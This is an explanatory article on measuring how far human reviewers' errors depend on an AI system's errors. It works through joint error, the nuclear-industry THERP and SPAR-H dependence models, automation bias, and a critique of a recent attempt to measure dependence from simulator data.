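# How independent human reviewers are of an AI system's recommendations

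## What does it mean for a reviewer to be independent of an AI system?

The reviewer of an AI system is a person who sees the system's recommendation on a case and can accept, change or reject it. For example, a radiologist reviews software that marks suspicious areas on a scan, and a loan officer reviews a credit model that recommends approving or declining an applicant. Hospitals, banks and regulators rely on reviewers mainly to catch the system's mistakes before they affect a patient or a borrower. The EU AI Act also makes human oversight a condition of deploying diagnostic AI, as *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) notes.

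The idea is older than AI, and safety engineers call it defence in depth. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe it as layers of independent safeguards, so that when one fails another can still prevent the harm. They give the example of vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which all fail sometimes but together cut infections substantially. How much a second layer adds depends on whether it is independent of the first, and independence has an exact meaning in probability theory.

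### Joint error and the two-by-two table

Suppose an AI system gets 500 of 10,000 cases wrong, or 5%. A reviewer who works through the same cases without the AI output gets 10% wrong, which is the reviewer's *unaided error rate*. Specialists in human reliability analysis, the engineering practice of estimating how often people fail at defined tasks, call this rate the basic human error probability.

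For safety, what matters is how many of the 500 AI errors get past the reviewer. A case in which the AI system is wrong and the reviewer lets the error stand is a *joint error*. Counting joint errors requires the *conditional error rate*, which is how often the reviewer is wrong in the cases where the AI system is wrong. With $A$ for "the AI system is wrong" and $R$ for "the reviewer is wrong":

$$P(A \text{ and } R) = P(A) \times P(R \mid A)$$

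This equation always holds. *Independence* is the special case in which the reviewer's error rate is the same whether or not the AI system is wrong, so that $P(R \mid A) = P(R \mid \text{not } A)$. Both probabilities then equal the reviewer's overall error rate of 10%, and the joint error rate is the product of the two separate rates: 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 50 cases in 10,000.

| | Reviewer wrong | Reviewer right | Total |
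|---|---|---|---|
| AI system wrong | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| AI system right | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

A reviewer who repeats every AI error has a conditional error rate of 100%, so 500 errors pass instead of 50. This reviewer's overall error rate can still be 10%, made up of 500 errors shared with the AI system and 500 others. The four cells become 500, 0, 500 and 9,000. A validation study that tested the AI system and the reviewer separately would still measure 95% and 90% accuracy, although this reviewer catches none of the AI system's errors.

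Most reviewers presumably fall between these extremes. The *degree of dependence* expresses where, as the distance of the conditional error rate from the unaided error rate (0%) towards certain failure (100%):

$$d = \frac{P(R \mid A) - P(R)}{1 - P(R)}$$

A reviewer who misses 55% of the AI system's errors has a degree of dependence of 0.45 / 0.90 = 50% and lets 275 errors through. Reliability engineers commonly use five fixed levels on this scale, taken from THERP (the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction).

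*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) uses a related measure, *excess joint error*, which is the actual rate of joint errors minus the product of the two error rates. It is zero when the errors are independent, positive when they overlap more than chance predicts, and negative when they overlap less. For the reviewer who repeats every AI error, it is 4.5 percentage points, or 450 cases. If the two overall error rates stay fixed, each additional joint error means one fewer case where only the reviewer is wrong and one fewer where only the AI system is wrong and the reviewer could have corrected it.

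Shi and colleagues applied this to 3,957 questions on safety-relevant tasks such as spotting deception or unsafe plans. Committees of three people without AI help answered 62.5% of all questions correctly, but only 36.7% of the questions the AI model Sonnet got wrong. Committee and model were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were independent.

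### What the multiplication assumes

Multiplying the AI system's error rate by the reviewer's is an attractive way to estimate their combined error rate because it needs only two numbers, which most organisations have or can get. People usually mention that this assumes the errors are independent, but it also assumes that the right answer is always chosen when the reviewer and the AI system disagree.

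In the table, the reviewer and the AI system disagree in 1,400 cases. To leave only 50 errors, the final decision has to follow the reviewer in 450 of these cases and the AI system in the other 950, but nobody knows at the time which cases are which. If the reviewer's answer always prevails, the 50 joint errors remain and the reviewer adds 950 *wrongful overrides*, in which a wrong decision replaces a correct AI recommendation. That makes 1,000 errors, twice as many as the AI system makes alone. If the AI system's answer always prevails, there are 500 errors and the review has no effect. Even an arbiter who settles 95% of the disagreements correctly adds 70 errors to the 50 joint errors, more than doubling the total.

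*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a general version of this. If the shared answer stands whenever the person and the AI agree, the combination is more accurate than both the person alone and the AI alone only if the person is right in most of the disagreements where the final decision sides with the person, and the AI is right in most of those where the decision sides with the AI. In the running example, a reviewer who corrects 300 AI errors and makes 200 wrongful overrides leaves 500 − 300 + 200 = 400 errors, fewer than the AI system's 500 but far more than 50. The paper examines seven sets of clinical data, and the combination was more accurate than both the clinicians alone and the AI alone in only three. In the other four, clinicians who kept their own answer when the AI disagreed were wrong more often than right.

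*Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) proposes that two AI models label historical documents, with automatic acceptance where they agree and a human jury where they differ. It multiplies the models' error rates, on the explicit assumptions that their errors are independent and that the jury corrects every disagreement it sees. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), a reliability model for groups of AI agents, does not assume a perfect arbiter. Whatever rule settles disagreements has its own failure probability, and adding agents cannot push the whole system's failure rate below that probability. A human reviewer who takes over the disputed cases can also fail.

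*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) applies the multiplication to laboratory safety. The paper responds to LabSafety Bench, a test of how well AI models recognise laboratory hazards. The test's developers called current models unsafe for the lab because none exceeded 70% accuracy. Radpour objects that this judges the model in isolation. A hazard goes unnoticed only if the researcher and the model both miss it, so a researcher who catches 80% of hazards and a model that catches 70% would together miss 6% (0.2 × 0.3). With a model that catches 60%, they would miss 8%. For a tired researcher on a night shift who catches only half, the 70% model would cut missed hazards from 50% to 15%.

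Radpour's argument requires the researcher's and the model's errors to be only weakly correlated, and Radpour identifies uncritical deference to wrong AI output as the most dangerous situation. The gain also depends on the researcher acting on the model's warning. That condition is easier to meet here than in diagnosis or lending, since one alarm is enough to make people stop and look, and Radpour accepts that there will be false alarms. But Radpour does not measure the correlation, and the calculation has no term for it. Radpour expects little overlap in errors because a language model does not get tired or develop tunnel vision. That seems right for lapses of attention, but it is less convincing for hazards that are hard to recognise from the available information, because the researcher and the model may both miss them.

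Multiplying the two miss rates also requires errors that are completely uncorrelated, not just weakly correlated. With miss rates of 20% and 30%, the share of hazards that both parties miss could be anywhere from 0% to 20%. Shi and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of human committees and AI models, on quite different tasks. If that value held in the laboratory, both parties would miss about 13.5% of hazards instead of 6%. The model would still be worth having, but it would bring less than half of the gain that Radpour calculates.

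### Shared difficulty and influence

In Radpour's setting, the AI system checks the person. A reviewer comes after the AI system and has usually seen its answer, which is another way their errors can become dependent. *Shared difficulty* is dependence that arises because the same cases are hard for both the reviewer and the AI system, though neither has seen the other's answer. *Influence* is dependence that arises because the reviewer has seen the AI system's recommendation.

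One of the datasets that Campagner and colleagues analysed lets us examine each separately. Twenty-one endoscopists diagnosed 504 video clips of colorectal lesions, first on their own and then again after seeing the output of a real AI tool. In their first readings, they were wrong 23% of the time overall, but 48% of the time when the AI was also wrong. Endoscopist and AI were both wrong in 1,371 of these 10,580 readings, compared with about 663 expected if their errors were independent. The endoscopists had not yet seen the AI's output, so the excess reflects shared difficulty rather than influence. Some of the excess may arise only because one type of lesion is harder to diagnose than the other. Campagner and colleagues define independence separately for patients with and without the condition, whereas these counts combine the two groups.

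In the cases where the AI was wrong, the endoscopists' error rate rose from 48% to 58% after they saw its output. In 540 readings an endoscopist gave up a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one, while in 245 an endoscopist corrected a mistake they had at first shared with the AI. The degree of dependence rose from about 32% to about 46%. The advice still helped overall, raising total accuracy from 77% to 80%, because errors fell from 14% to 5.5% in the cases where the AI was right.

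Two invented cases show how shared difficulty and influence can arise in lending. In the case of shared difficulty, an applicant has a large debt to a lender that does not report to the credit bureau. The credit model predicts repayment, and a loan officer who has not seen the prediction reads the same file and reaches the same conclusion. Both are wrong because the file is incomplete. In the case of influence, the file includes bank statements that show several bounced rent payments. The model rates the applicant as low risk, and the officer, who would normally have read the statements, sees the rating and skips them. Hiding the rating until the officer has decided would prevent the second mistake but not the first.

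Engineers would call the errors over the unreported debt *common-cause errors*, meaning errors by two parties that share one cause, such as a missing record or a misleading image. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) defines common cause failures as failures of several items, otherwise considered independent, that result from a single cause, and notes that they make redundancy less effective. When both parties also fail in the same way, as the model and the officer do here, the term is *common-mode error*. Usage varies between standards, but a definition reproduced in the *Common-Cause Failure* entry of the IADC Lexicon, from the drilling industry, also requires that the failures not be consequences of one another. By that definition, the officer who skipped the bank statements did not commit a common-cause error, because the model's mistake helped cause the officer's.

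*Automation bias* is the usual name for this second kind of mistake, which is giving an automated recommendation more weight than it deserves. In an error of commission, the person follows wrong advice, as when a loan officer declines a sound applicant because the model recommended it. In an error of omission, the person misses something because the system did not flag it, such as a forged payslip that passed the fraud check. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports both kinds of error. Participants acted on false alerts from prescribing software, and when the software failed to raise an alert, they missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than participants who had no such software. In the two-by-two table, automation bias moves cases from the cell of 450, where the reviewer's own judgement would have been correct, into the cell of joint errors.

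*Anchoring* is staying too close to a value seen before forming one's own estimate. It matters most where the recommendation is a number, such as a tumour measurement or a credit limit. For example, a loan officer who would have set a limit of $6,000 might see the AI system propose $12,000, think it too high, and settle on $10,000. The bank will record that the officer overruled the system, even though the limit is $4,000 higher than the officer would have chosen alone.

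## How do reliability engineers estimate the joint error of a second checker?

Testing an AI system and its reviewer separately does not reveal the conditional error rate. Nuclear engineers have long had the same problem with people who check each other's work. They may know how often a technician leaves a valve in the wrong position but have no figures on how often the colleague who checks it overlooks the mistake.

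Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann proposed a way to estimate this joint error as part of the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). The method's main text, Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, gives analysts models and estimated error probabilities for the tasks people carry out in nuclear plants. It circulated as a draft from 1980, and the final version came out in 1983.

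Swain and Guttmann meant their dependence model as a fallback. They thought the best method was to collect data on both tasks and count how often the second fails after the first has failed. Without such data, an analyst who knows the tasks can judge the conditional error rate directly. Analysts who want more help can decide roughly how dependent the two tasks are and use the model's equation to calculate the rate. Swain and Guttmann mainly had in mind one person's successive tasks, such as setting two switches in a row, but they also apply their reasoning to one person checking another.

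### The five levels of dependence

Because an exact degree of dependence is hard to judge, Swain and Guttmann reduced the range to five levels. Each level has an equation that converts the checker's unaided error rate, $k$, into a conditional error rate. The last two columns show the results for the 500 cases that the AI system gets wrong in the running example, first for the reviewer with an unaided error rate of 10% and then for one with a rate of 1%.

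| Level of dependence | Conditional error rate | AI errors that pass, $k$ = 0.10 | AI errors that pass, $k$ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $k$ | 50 | 5 |
| Low | $(1 + 19k)/20$ | 73 | 30 |
| Moderate | $(1 + 6k)/7$ | 114 | 76 |
| High | $(1 + k)/2$ | 275 | 253 |
| Complete | 1 | 500 | 500 |

All five equations have the same general form:

$$P(R \mid A) = a + (1 - a)k$$

Here $a$ is the degree of dependence. It equals 0 at the zero level, 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2 at the three intermediate levels, and 1 at the complete level. Swain and Guttmann give the intermediate values as 5%, 15% and 50%.

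One way to read the formula is that the checker goes along with the worker's error in a share $a$ of the cases and works as if alone in the rest. At high dependence, the reviewer with $k$ = 0.10 goes along with the AI system in 250 of the 500 wrong cases. In the other 250, the reviewer misses the usual 10%, or 25, for a total of 275 missed errors.

The last column shows how little a reviewer's skill can matter. If the errors are independent, a reviewer who is ten times as accurate lets through 5 AI errors instead of 50. At high dependence, the same improvement only reduces the number from 275 to 253. The better reviewer's result depends almost entirely on which level the analyst picks, because moving from low to high dependence multiplies the errors that pass by more than eight. When the unaided error rate is 1% or less, *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear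 Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) lets analysts skip the equations and use conditional error rates of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.5 for low, moderate and high dependence.

The figure of 253 joint errors is possible only if seeing the AI system's output causes the reviewer to make additional errors. A reviewer who is wrong in 1% of 10,000 cases when working alone makes 100 errors, so shared difficulty alone could produce at most 100 joint errors. That corresponds to a conditional error rate of 20% and a degree of dependence of about 19%. Any joint errors above 100 must come from the AI system's influence on the reviewer. An analyst who assigns high dependence to a very accurate reviewer is therefore assuming that seeing the recommendation makes the reviewer considerably less accurate on the cases the AI system gets wrong.

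The model covers only positive dependence, in which one failure makes another more likely. Swain and Guttmann accept that negative dependence also occurs, for example when someone takes extra care after a mistake or when two colleagues are rivals. They left it out because they considered it rare in the cooperative atmosphere of a nuclear plant. Bell and Swain tell analysts who expect negative dependence to estimate its effect directly.

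### Where the fractions come from

Swain and Guttmann chose 5%, 15% and 50% by trying several scales and keeping the one whose results they found believable for the error rates usual in nuclear plants. They did not derive these figures from observations of checkers.

Reliability engineers started from a rule in WASH-1400, the American reactor safety study of 1975, which had no level for low dependence. For moderate dependence, the study took the geometric mean of the joint error rates for zero and complete dependence. In the running example these rates are 0.5% and 5%, so the geometric mean is √(0.005 × 0.05), about 1.6%, or 158 cases. For high dependence, the study took the geometric mean of the moderate and complete rates, which gives 281 cases.

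The newer equations give higher failure estimates than the geometric mean only when the unaided error rate is small. Swain and Guttmann had such rates in mind when they described the newer estimates as somewhat higher. At moderate dependence and an unaided error rate of 1%, the old rule predicts that 50 AI errors will get through and the new one predicts 76. At 10%, the old rule predicts 158 and the new one 114. The two rules give the same estimate at an unaided error rate of about 3% for moderate dependence and about 9% for high dependence. Reviewers of difficult scans or loan files can easily have higher error rates than these, in which case the newer rule gives the lower failure estimate.

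Swain and Guttmann considered a logarithmic version of the new scale, which amounts to the old rule with a low level of dependence added. They rejected it because it gave very small joint error rates. For two tasks that each fail with probability 0.003, low dependence on this scale gives a rate of about 0.00004. They thought an analyst who believed such a figure would often underestimate the effect of human error.

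Swain and Guttmann had also used a scale with equal steps, on which low, moderate and high dependence raise the second task's failure probability a quarter, half and three quarters of the way to 1. This scale had the opposite fault, because even low dependence raised the estimate too much. If two tasks each fail with probability 0.01, the joint error rate is 0.0001 when they are independent and about 0.0025 at low dependence, which is 25 times as high. With the 5% step they finally chose for low dependence, it is about six times as high.

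They called the final fractions interim values when introducing them, and doubted that anyone would fully solve the problem of finding a model that is both statistically sound and realistic about people. The precise-looking equations are best understood as a way to make analysts' judgements consistent with one another. Only data can show whether the equations match what checkers do.

### How an analyst chooses a level

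The analyst's main task is therefore to choose the level of dependence. Swain and Guttmann say there are no set rules for this, but they offer guidelines. Dependence increases when two tasks are close together in time and place, or when they are functionally related, meaning that the person doing them sees them as belonging together. It also increases when the two people are similar in status, training, responsibility and other social or psychological respects. An analyst who hesitates between two levels should choose the higher one, which gives the more cautious estimate of joint failure.

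They illustrate the levels with someone preparing an income tax return:

- The taxpayer gives a tax firm a record of expenses that is wrong but believable. The firm has no way to check it, so dependence is complete.
- The taxpayer and the firm each prepare a return separately. Their arithmetic errors have zero dependence.
- The taxpayer works alone and checks a column of figures immediately by adding it from top to bottom again. Dependence is high.
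- The taxpayer checks the column by adding upwards instead. Dependence is low, but it isn't zero, because a handwritten 3 that looks like an 8 can mislead the taxpayer both times.
- The taxpayer waits 24 hours and repeats the work without looking at the first attempt. For arithmetic, dependence is zero. For an ambiguous instruction in the form, it is high or complete, because the taxpayer will probably read the instruction the same way again.

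The example shows that the level of dependence varies with the type of error as well as with the pair of people. Waiting a day removes arithmetic slips but not misunderstandings, and the tax firm's care doesn't help if the expenses it was given are wrong. A loan officer who reviews a credit model's recommendation is in the firm's position when the file leaves out a debt. The officer is closer to the taxpayer who adds upwards when the model has only overlooked something in the file and the officer reads the file in a different order.

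Errors of omission and commission may also need different levels of dependence. Swain and Guttmann describe an operator who opens two valves by turning a pair of switches at once, one with each hand. If the operator forgets one switch, they will almost certainly forget the other, so dependence is complete for omissions. Complete dependence is also a sensible assumption for turning the switches the wrong way if both turn clockwise, but probably not if they mirror each other. Similarly, a radiologist might rarely look beyond the areas the software has marked, which means high dependence for missed tumours, but judge each marked area quite independently.

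Bell and Swain give a short procedure for choosing the level of dependence. The analyst first asks whether there is any dependence, then whether it is complete. If it is somewhere in between, the analyst assigns low dependence when the situation is much closer to zero, high dependence when it is very close to complete, and moderate dependence when neither description clearly fits. Alternatively, the analyst can estimate a percentage and take the nearest level. For example, if the analyst expects a checker to miss about half of a worker's errors, the nearest level is high dependence, provided that the checker's unaided error rate is low.

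By that point, the analyst has already adjusted the unaided error rate for the working conditions. In Bell and Swain's worked example, operators respond to a leak in the reactor's cooling system. The nominal probability of forgetting a step is 0.01. Bell and Swain double it because the operators are under moderately high stress, then double it again, to 0.04, for work outside the control room that requires protective clothing. They acknowledge that some analysts might find this too cautious. The uncertainty ranges around the handbook's error rates are also based on judgement rather than counts of errors. Both $k$ and $a$ are therefore estimates, though an organisation can measure a reviewer's unaided error rate fairly easily by giving them cases without the AI output.

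Swain and Guttmann distinguish direct dependence, in which the outcome of one task changes the conditions for the next, from common-cause dependence, in which something like stress or a shared expectation affects both. They say the distinction is not very useful to them, and the guidelines use a single level of dependence to cover both kinds. That may be enough for predicting how often a plant fails. It is less useful to an organisation that wants to improve its reviews, because influence between reviewers and shared difficulty need different remedies.

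### Why zero dependence needs a justification

Swain and Guttmann call zero dependence between a worker and a checker "most unusual". Complete dependence between two people is also unusual, though less so, and they expect the actual level to fall in between. They assume zero dependence for some tasks, such as reading two unrelated instruments during a routine round. But when one person checks another's work, an analyst has to justify multiplying the two error rates.

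They also distrust very small estimates. Their general figure for the probability of a human error is 0.003. If two tasks each fail with that probability and are independent, both fail with probability 0.000009, which they call unbelievably low for most human actions. At low dependence the joint probability is about 0.00015, some 17 times as high. Whenever the estimate for a worker and a checker is extremely low, the analyst should reconsider the level of dependence, the unaided error rates, or both.

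One of their examples shows how much multiplying individual error probabilities can underestimate the joint error. A technician checks the calibration of three instruments with the same test equipment. If the probability of error is 0.01 for each instrument and the errors are independent, all three will be wrong one time in a million. But the technician sets up the equipment only once, and a setup mistake, which also has a probability of 0.01, makes all three calibrations wrong unless the technician notices. WASH-1400 assumed that the technician would adjust the first instrument without suspicion, would become suspicious nine times out of ten when the second also needed adjusting, and would otherwise adjust the third as well. The probability that all three are wrong is then 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, a thousand times the figure for independent errors.

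Swain and Guttmann used a direct estimate here instead of the five levels because they had more confidence in it. They also worked out a more detailed version in which half of the setup mistakes lead to large miscalibrations. A large miscalibration makes the technician suspicious 90% of the time at the first instrument and 99% of the time at the second, so only one in a thousand gets past both. One in ten small miscalibrations gets past both. The same technician therefore has very different conditional error rates depending on how strange the wrong result looks. This presumably applies to AI recommendations too. A reviewer may catch nearly every absurd recommendation but very few of the plausible wrong ones, and a single value of $a$ averages over both.

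For chains of more than two tasks, THERP simplifies further by assuming that each task depends only on the one immediately before it. Suppose a second human reviewer, also with an unaided error rate of 10%, checks the first reviewer's decisions, and dependence is high at both steps. Of the 500 AI errors, 275 pass the first reviewer and 55% of those, about 151, pass the second. If the errors were independent, 5 would pass both. Swain and Guttmann admit that ignoring the earlier tasks is not entirely valid, but they considered a finer model pointless while the basic error rates were so uncertain. The simplification is harder to accept if both reviewers see the AI output, because the original recommendation can then mislead the second reviewer directly.

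### What dependence does to correct recommendations

THERP also has matching equations for tasks that follow a success, in which dependence makes another success more likely. At high dependence, a person who normally succeeds 90% of the time succeeds 95% of the time after a success. In general, the error rate after a success falls from $k$ to $(1 - a)k$.

Swain and Guttmann warn that dependence can raise or lower the failure rate of a whole system. In their example, a system with three valves works if the third valve and at least one of the other two are in the right position. With one set of error rates, assuming high dependence between the three human tasks raises the estimated failure probability from 0.011 to 0.014. In a second version, the operator is more likely to make a mistake with the third valve, and assuming high dependence lowers the estimate from 0.051 to 0.038. This is mainly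 because success with the earlier valves makes success with the third more likely.

For a reviewer, an error after a success is a wrongful override. If the reviewer's answer always prevails, adding up both kinds of error gives a simple formula for the total error rate, where $p$ is the AI system's error rate:

$$\text{total error rate} = a p + (1 - a) k$$

This is a weighted average of the AI system's error rate and the reviewer's. In the running example, the reviewer with $k$ = 0.10 makes 1,000 errors in total at zero dependence, 750 at high dependence and 500 at complete dependence. As dependence increases, more AI errors get through, but wrongful overrides fall faster, from 950 to 475 to none. For the better reviewer with $k$ = 0.01, the AI errors that get through rise faster than wrongful overrides fall, so the total rises from 100 to 300 to 500.

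So dependence worsens overall accuracy only when the reviewer is more accurate than the AI system. Otherwise it can still do harm, because overall accuracy counts all errors equally and some are worse than others. A bank may lose far more from a loan that defaults than from turning down a customer who would have repaid, and a hospital will usually care more about a missed tumour than about an unnecessary second scan. The formula also assumes that a reviewer follows right and wrong recommendations equally often, which would mean the reviewer can't tell them apart beyond what the unaided error rate reflects.

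### How SPAR-H treats dependence

Nuclear risk studies use the five levels well beyond THERP. In THERP, the levels are applied to single steps, such as pressing a button or turning a switch. SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk–Human Reliability Analysis), a simplified method published in 2005, adapts them to whole human failure events, each of which usually includes several tasks with many such steps.

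Whaley and Kelly (2012), in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, argue that dependence is the rule among the steps within a task, and the analyst has to justify assuming independence. Between whole events, independence is more likely, and the analyst should assume dependence only for a compelling reason. The analyst considers whether the same person or crew is involved, how much time passes, whether the location changes and whether there are new cues. SPAR-H includes a table for assigning the level of dependence, but Whaley and Kelly encourage analysts to depart from it if they can justify another level and document why.

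In their account, dependence between events comes from mindset. Operators who misunderstand what is happening in the plant will keep taking wrong actions for as long as the misunderstanding lasts. The chance of a second error therefore depends on the type of the first. An operator who understands the situation but presses the wrong button is no more likely to make a mistake in the next event, while one who has misdiagnosed the situation is. A wrong diagnosis can persist because feedback is missing or misleading, because the operator disbelieves the instruments, or because the situation resembles a familiar one.

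New information can break the dependence, but only if it changes how the operators understand the situation. It may come from an alarm, a procedure, a colleague from outside the crew or time away that lets someone return with a fresh view. If the operators explain it away, the dependence remains. According to Whaley and Kelly, even a different crew or a long delay does not guarantee independence, because people in the same organisation may share assumptions.

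Being a different person from the "worker" is not enough reason to presume that a reviewer is largely independent of an AI system. The reasoning behind that presumption does not apply here, because the reviewer and the AI system answer the same question, usually from the same file, and nothing new has arrived that could correct a wrong first impression. THERP's guidelines also suggest dependence, since the two judgements are close in time and as functionally related as they could be.

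Whaley and Kelly offer their advice as points to consider, not official rules, and say that nobody had yet evaluated much of it for use in current risk models. They also warn against counting the same cause twice. If an analyst has already raised the error rates of both events because of poor training or time pressure, adding a dependence adjustment for the same reason exaggerates the risk. An analyst studying AI review would make the same mistake by measuring the reviewer's error rate only on difficult cases and then adding dependence because the cases are difficult.

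The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a newer model in 2021 that gives less weight to such lists of common features. Analysts using it work out how the failure of one action changes the context of the next, and which mental processes are then more likely to fail. To apply it to a reviewer, they would ask how a wrong recommendation affects the review, for example whether the reviewer stops searching once the AI system has offered an answer.

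### Minimum values for joint human error

Even when analysts choose a level of dependence for each pair of tasks, the joint error probability for a long chain of tasks can be implausibly small. Three checkers who each miss 1% of errors would together miss one in a million if they were independent. Some analysts therefore set a minimum joint probability and use it whenever the calculation gives a smaller number.

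The usual floor comes from guidance on good practice in human reliability analysis that the NRC issued in April 2005. *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA* (Presley, Parry and colleagues, 2016) recounts that the guidance suggests keeping the combined probability of all human failures in one accident sequence at or above about one in 100,000, unless the analyst can justify a lower value, because rare events outside the analysis, even a heart attack, could defeat several actions at once. Later documents repeated the figure, sometimes lowering it to one in a million. Presley and colleagues think the floor may have been meant only as a trigger for a second look, but many analysts have treated it as an absolute limit.

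One good reason for a floor is that risk models discard sequences with very small probabilities, so an analyst who wrongly assumes independence can cause the model to drop an important sequence before anyone reviews it. Another is that methods for assessing dependence vary widely in quality, and none covers everything that can go wrong with people. Presley and colleagues cite a review of 35 operating events at nuclear plants, most of which involved six to twelve failures that were insignificant individually but had a cumulative effect.

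The objections to a floor are partly technical. Suppose two accident sequences begin with the same event, and the analyst raises the joint human error probability of each to a floor of 0.00001. Together they contribute 0.00002. But if the floor represents the chance of a single heart attack that would cause both, the correct total is 0.00001, and the higher total counts the heart attack twice. A floor also gives the same value to a sequence with two or three opportunities for recovery and one with four or five, which could mislead a plant about where to focus its training. Nor does it show what would make the operators more reliable.

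For a single reviewer of an AI system, these floors have no practical effect. Even with independent errors, the joint error rate in the running example is 0.5%, which is 500 times the NRC's suggested minimum. The floors become relevant when an organisation uses several reviews and multiplies their error rates to claim a very high level of safety. The floor is then a crude but useful reminder that some causes of error will affect every reviewer.

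### The beta factor for equipment

Engineers have the same problem with machines, since two backup pumps of the same design, serviced by the same team, may fail for the same reason. Whaley and Kelly mention several models for such common-cause failures. The simplest is the *beta factor*, the share of a component's failures that come from a cause that disables all the redundant components together.

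If each of two pumps fails with probability $Q$ when needed, a share $\beta$ of those failures affects both pumps and the rest are independent. The probability that both fail is then approximately:

$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \beta Q + \left[(1 - \beta) Q\right]^2$$

If each pump has a failure probability of 0.01, and the beta factor is an illustrative 10%, shared causes disable both pumps with probability 0.001, and two separate failures coincide with probability 0.000081. The total is about 0.0011, eleven times the 0.0001 obtained by multiplying the two pumps' failure probabilities. Almost all of the total comes from shared causes, so halving the pumps' separate failures would barely reduce it.

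The beta factor plays nearly the same role as the degree of dependence in THERP. In this example, the second pump fails in about 10.8% of the cases in which the first one does, while THERP's general formula with $a$ = 0.1 and $k$ = 0.01 gives 10.9%. But the beta factor describes similar components that fail from a common cause, and engineers can estimate it by counting how often failure records show redundant components failing together. A reviewer and an AI system are not similar components, and the reviewer can also fail because the AI system did, whereas in this model one pump's failure can't cause the other's. A value of $a$ for a reviewer has to include that influence, so it can't be taken from equipment data. An organisation that records both the AI system's and the reviewer's answers can still estimate it by the same kind of counting.

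## How well supported are the engineers' adjustments?

An estimate of joint error can depend far more on the chosen level of dependence than on the reviewer's skill, so the fractions assigned to the levels should be well supported. Yang and Park (2026) argue in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that Swain and Guttmann chose the values 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2 without a documented technical basis, and that engineers have used them unchanged for over forty years.

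### The handbook's own reasons

The handbook gives reasons, mainly that other scales produced less believable results, but these reasons are not data. Swain and Guttmann also left out any level between high and complete dependence because it would hardly change the estimated joint error. At high dependence the conditional error rate is already at least 50%, so complete dependence can at most double it. A doubling matters little to an analyst comparing one chance in a thousand with one in a million. But the reviewer with an unaided error rate of 10% would miss 275 of the 500 AI errors at high dependence and all 500 at complete dependence.

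They distrusted very low estimates, so they saw another advantage in how much the equations raise very small error rates. Low dependence raises an error rate of 10% to about 15%, but it raises a rate of 0.1% to about 5%.

The handbook's authors were also open about their general method. They first formed a view of how people perform, from experience and the available data, and then picked equations to fit it. They required the psychology to be sound and treated the mathematics as secondary. Yang and Park therefore go too far when they say there is no documented basis, but they are right that the basis is judgement rather than measurement, and that the handbook's authors expected someone to revise the values.

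### An attempt to measure dependence

Yang and Park tried to supply the missing measurements. They used an Idaho National Laboratory database of errors made by 36 student operators and 36 professionals on simplified reactor simulators. They analysed only the students, because the professionals rarely made mistakes on such a simple simulator. They chose a scenario in which students followed a written procedure to raise a reactor's power from 2% to 50%, and picked out eleven important actions.

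For each pair of actions, they counted the runs in which the earlier action failed ($w$) and the runs in which both failed ($m$). Solving THERP's general formula for the degree of dependence then gives:

$$a = \frac{m/w - k}{1 - k}$$

They show the results for eight pairs, which they label by the steps of the procedure:

| Steps | Runs | Runs in which both failed | Failure rate of the earlier step | Estimated degree of dependence |
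|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1, then 8.4 | 15 | 2 | 25% | 53% |
| 4.1, then 9.2 | 12 | 1 | 25% | 33% |
| 4.4.1, then 4.4.2 | 16 | 1 | 6% | 100% |
| 5.2, then 6.3.1 | 15 | 1 | 13% | 53% |
| 6.3.1, then 6.3.2 | 15 | 2 | 13% | 100% |
| 6.3.2, then 8.3 | 15 | 1 | 13% | 50% |
| 8.4, then 8.7.1 | 15 | 1 | 33% | 20% |
| 8.4, then 9.2 | 12 | 1 | 33% | 25% |

All eight estimates are above THERP's moderate level, but every pair in the table had at least one joint failure, and a pair with none would have had an estimate of zero. The high estimates therefore may not mean that analysts who assign low dependence are too optimistic.

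The estimates also come from very few failures, and six of the eight rest on a single joint failure. The 100% for steps 4.4.1 and 4.4.2 comes from one student who failed both. For steps 8.4 and 8.7.1, one of five failures on the earlier step was followed by a failure on the later one. That gives a conditional error rate of 20%, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 72%. The two estimates of 53% look like a small arithmetic error. Two joint failures out of four, or one out of two, would give 50%, and the higher figure seems to come from dividing rates that cover different numbers of runs.

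Yang and Park also had to assume a value for $k$, the rate at which students would fail the later action if nothing earlier had affected them. They set it at 0.001, SPAR-H's standard rate for carrying out an action, because they assumed that earlier actions had already influenced every error rate in the experiment. But students failed step 8.4 in a third of the runs. Using that rate as $k$ lowers the estimate for steps 4.1 and 8.4 from 53% to 30%. A third is probably too high, since it includes any effect of earlier mistakes, but 0.001 seems far too low for students who failed this often.

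Yang and Park used a regression to estimate how six features of the pairs affect dependence. Estimated dependence was 26 percentage points lower when the two actions used different areas of the display, 40 points lower when they were different types of task, and 22 points lower when the errors were of different types. It was 28 points higher when the actions involved different kinds of thinking. They suggest this is because diagnosing a problem and then acting on it often form one continuous task. They found no significant effect of being on the same page of the procedure or involving the same type of component.

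They don't state how many pairs went into the regression. The published t-statistics and p-values imply about 45 of the 55 pairs that eleven actions can form. Those pairs are much less evidence than they appear to be, because they come from the same small group of students and one student's mistake can count in several pairs. The regression explains 36.5% of the variation, and some of its predictions are poor. For steps 8.4 and 8.7.1, it predicts a degree of dependence of 68%, compared with the estimate of 20%. For two actions that differ only in the kind of thinking involved, it predicts 122%, which is impossible.

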